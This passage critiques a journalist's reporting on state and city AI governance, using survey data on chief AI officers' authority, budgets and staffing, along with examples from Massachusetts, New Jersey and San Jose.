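Of these officials, 72% have jurisdiction over every executive branch agency, but only 44% can set statewide AI policies and standards on their own. Another 16% share that authority, and just over half can enforce the policies. In addition, 56% said their state has no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges.

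State CIOs created most of the AI officer posts without a law or governor's order requiring them. This probably makes the posts quicker to set up and easier to abolish. It also means an AI officer may have to question projects that belong to their boss, the CIO.

NASCIO concluded that chief AI officers should have full authority to set and enforce standards. Its members are state technology officials, who have an interest in this recommendation because it would give them more influence over other agencies. Officials in almost any job will also say they need more staff. The answers about legal authority and budgets are more reliable, because whether an officer has a budget is a matter of fact.

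States are well ahead of local governments in having written AI policies. In the same survey, 97% of respondents said their state had AI policies or guidance, and 83% said agencies had a process for submitting proposed uses of AI for review. The federal bill that President Trump ordered in December 2025 would not affect such rules. But an officer who can't enforce a policy has to rely on agencies to follow it voluntarily, and enforcement in cities is the issue Edinger's article most needed to address.

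No article with Edinger's byline about a governor's AI executive order or task force has been found. Government Technology's news staff wrote the magazine's stories on AI appointments in Illinois and Maryland, and the available copy of its *Massachusetts Establishes AI Task Force by Executive Order* names no writer. The Massachusetts order set up a 26-person task force to study AI, advise the governor and disband 30 days after delivering a report. An order like this provides advice to the state, and any rules for state employees have to come later.

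### Benefits, risks and who measured them

The benefits in Edinger's articles are mostly faster and cheaper services, problems that cities catch early, and employees with better skills. The risks are mostly ones that managers face, such as handling sensitive data, worried staff, and an organization that isn't ready. She writes much less about the risk that a government's AI will make a mistake about a particular resident. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list bias, privacy, and data security among the challenges of AI for states and cities.

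Nearly all of Edinger's evidence comes from officials describing their own work. New Jersey's governor, for example, credited the state's AI strategist with helping thousands of employees get training in generative AI, but the number trained doesn't show whether they do their jobs better. The evidence from San Jose is more concrete. The city has trained over 1,000 employees since 2024, and they have built tools, including one that checks that emergency vehicles are fully equipped before they go out, according to StateScoop. Evaluating that tool would still require checking how many missing items it catches.

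Edinger's 2024 article couldn't have included the camera results because there weren't any yet. In April 2026, when the results had been public for six months, she wrote that the coalition had informed San Jose's AI pilots but didn't mention how the best-known pilot had turned out. One sentence with the scores for potholes and lived-in vehicles would have been more useful to a CIO considering the same cameras than the mayor's hopes for the coalition.

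Outside evidence suggests that San Jose is further along than most. The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), from Code for America, a nonprofit that works with governments on technology, compares the national picture to a pyramid. States have made broad progress in getting ready and are rapidly starting pilots, but few have expanded them, and large-scale impact is rare. The assessment counts appointing a chief AI officer as part of getting ready, the lowest stage.
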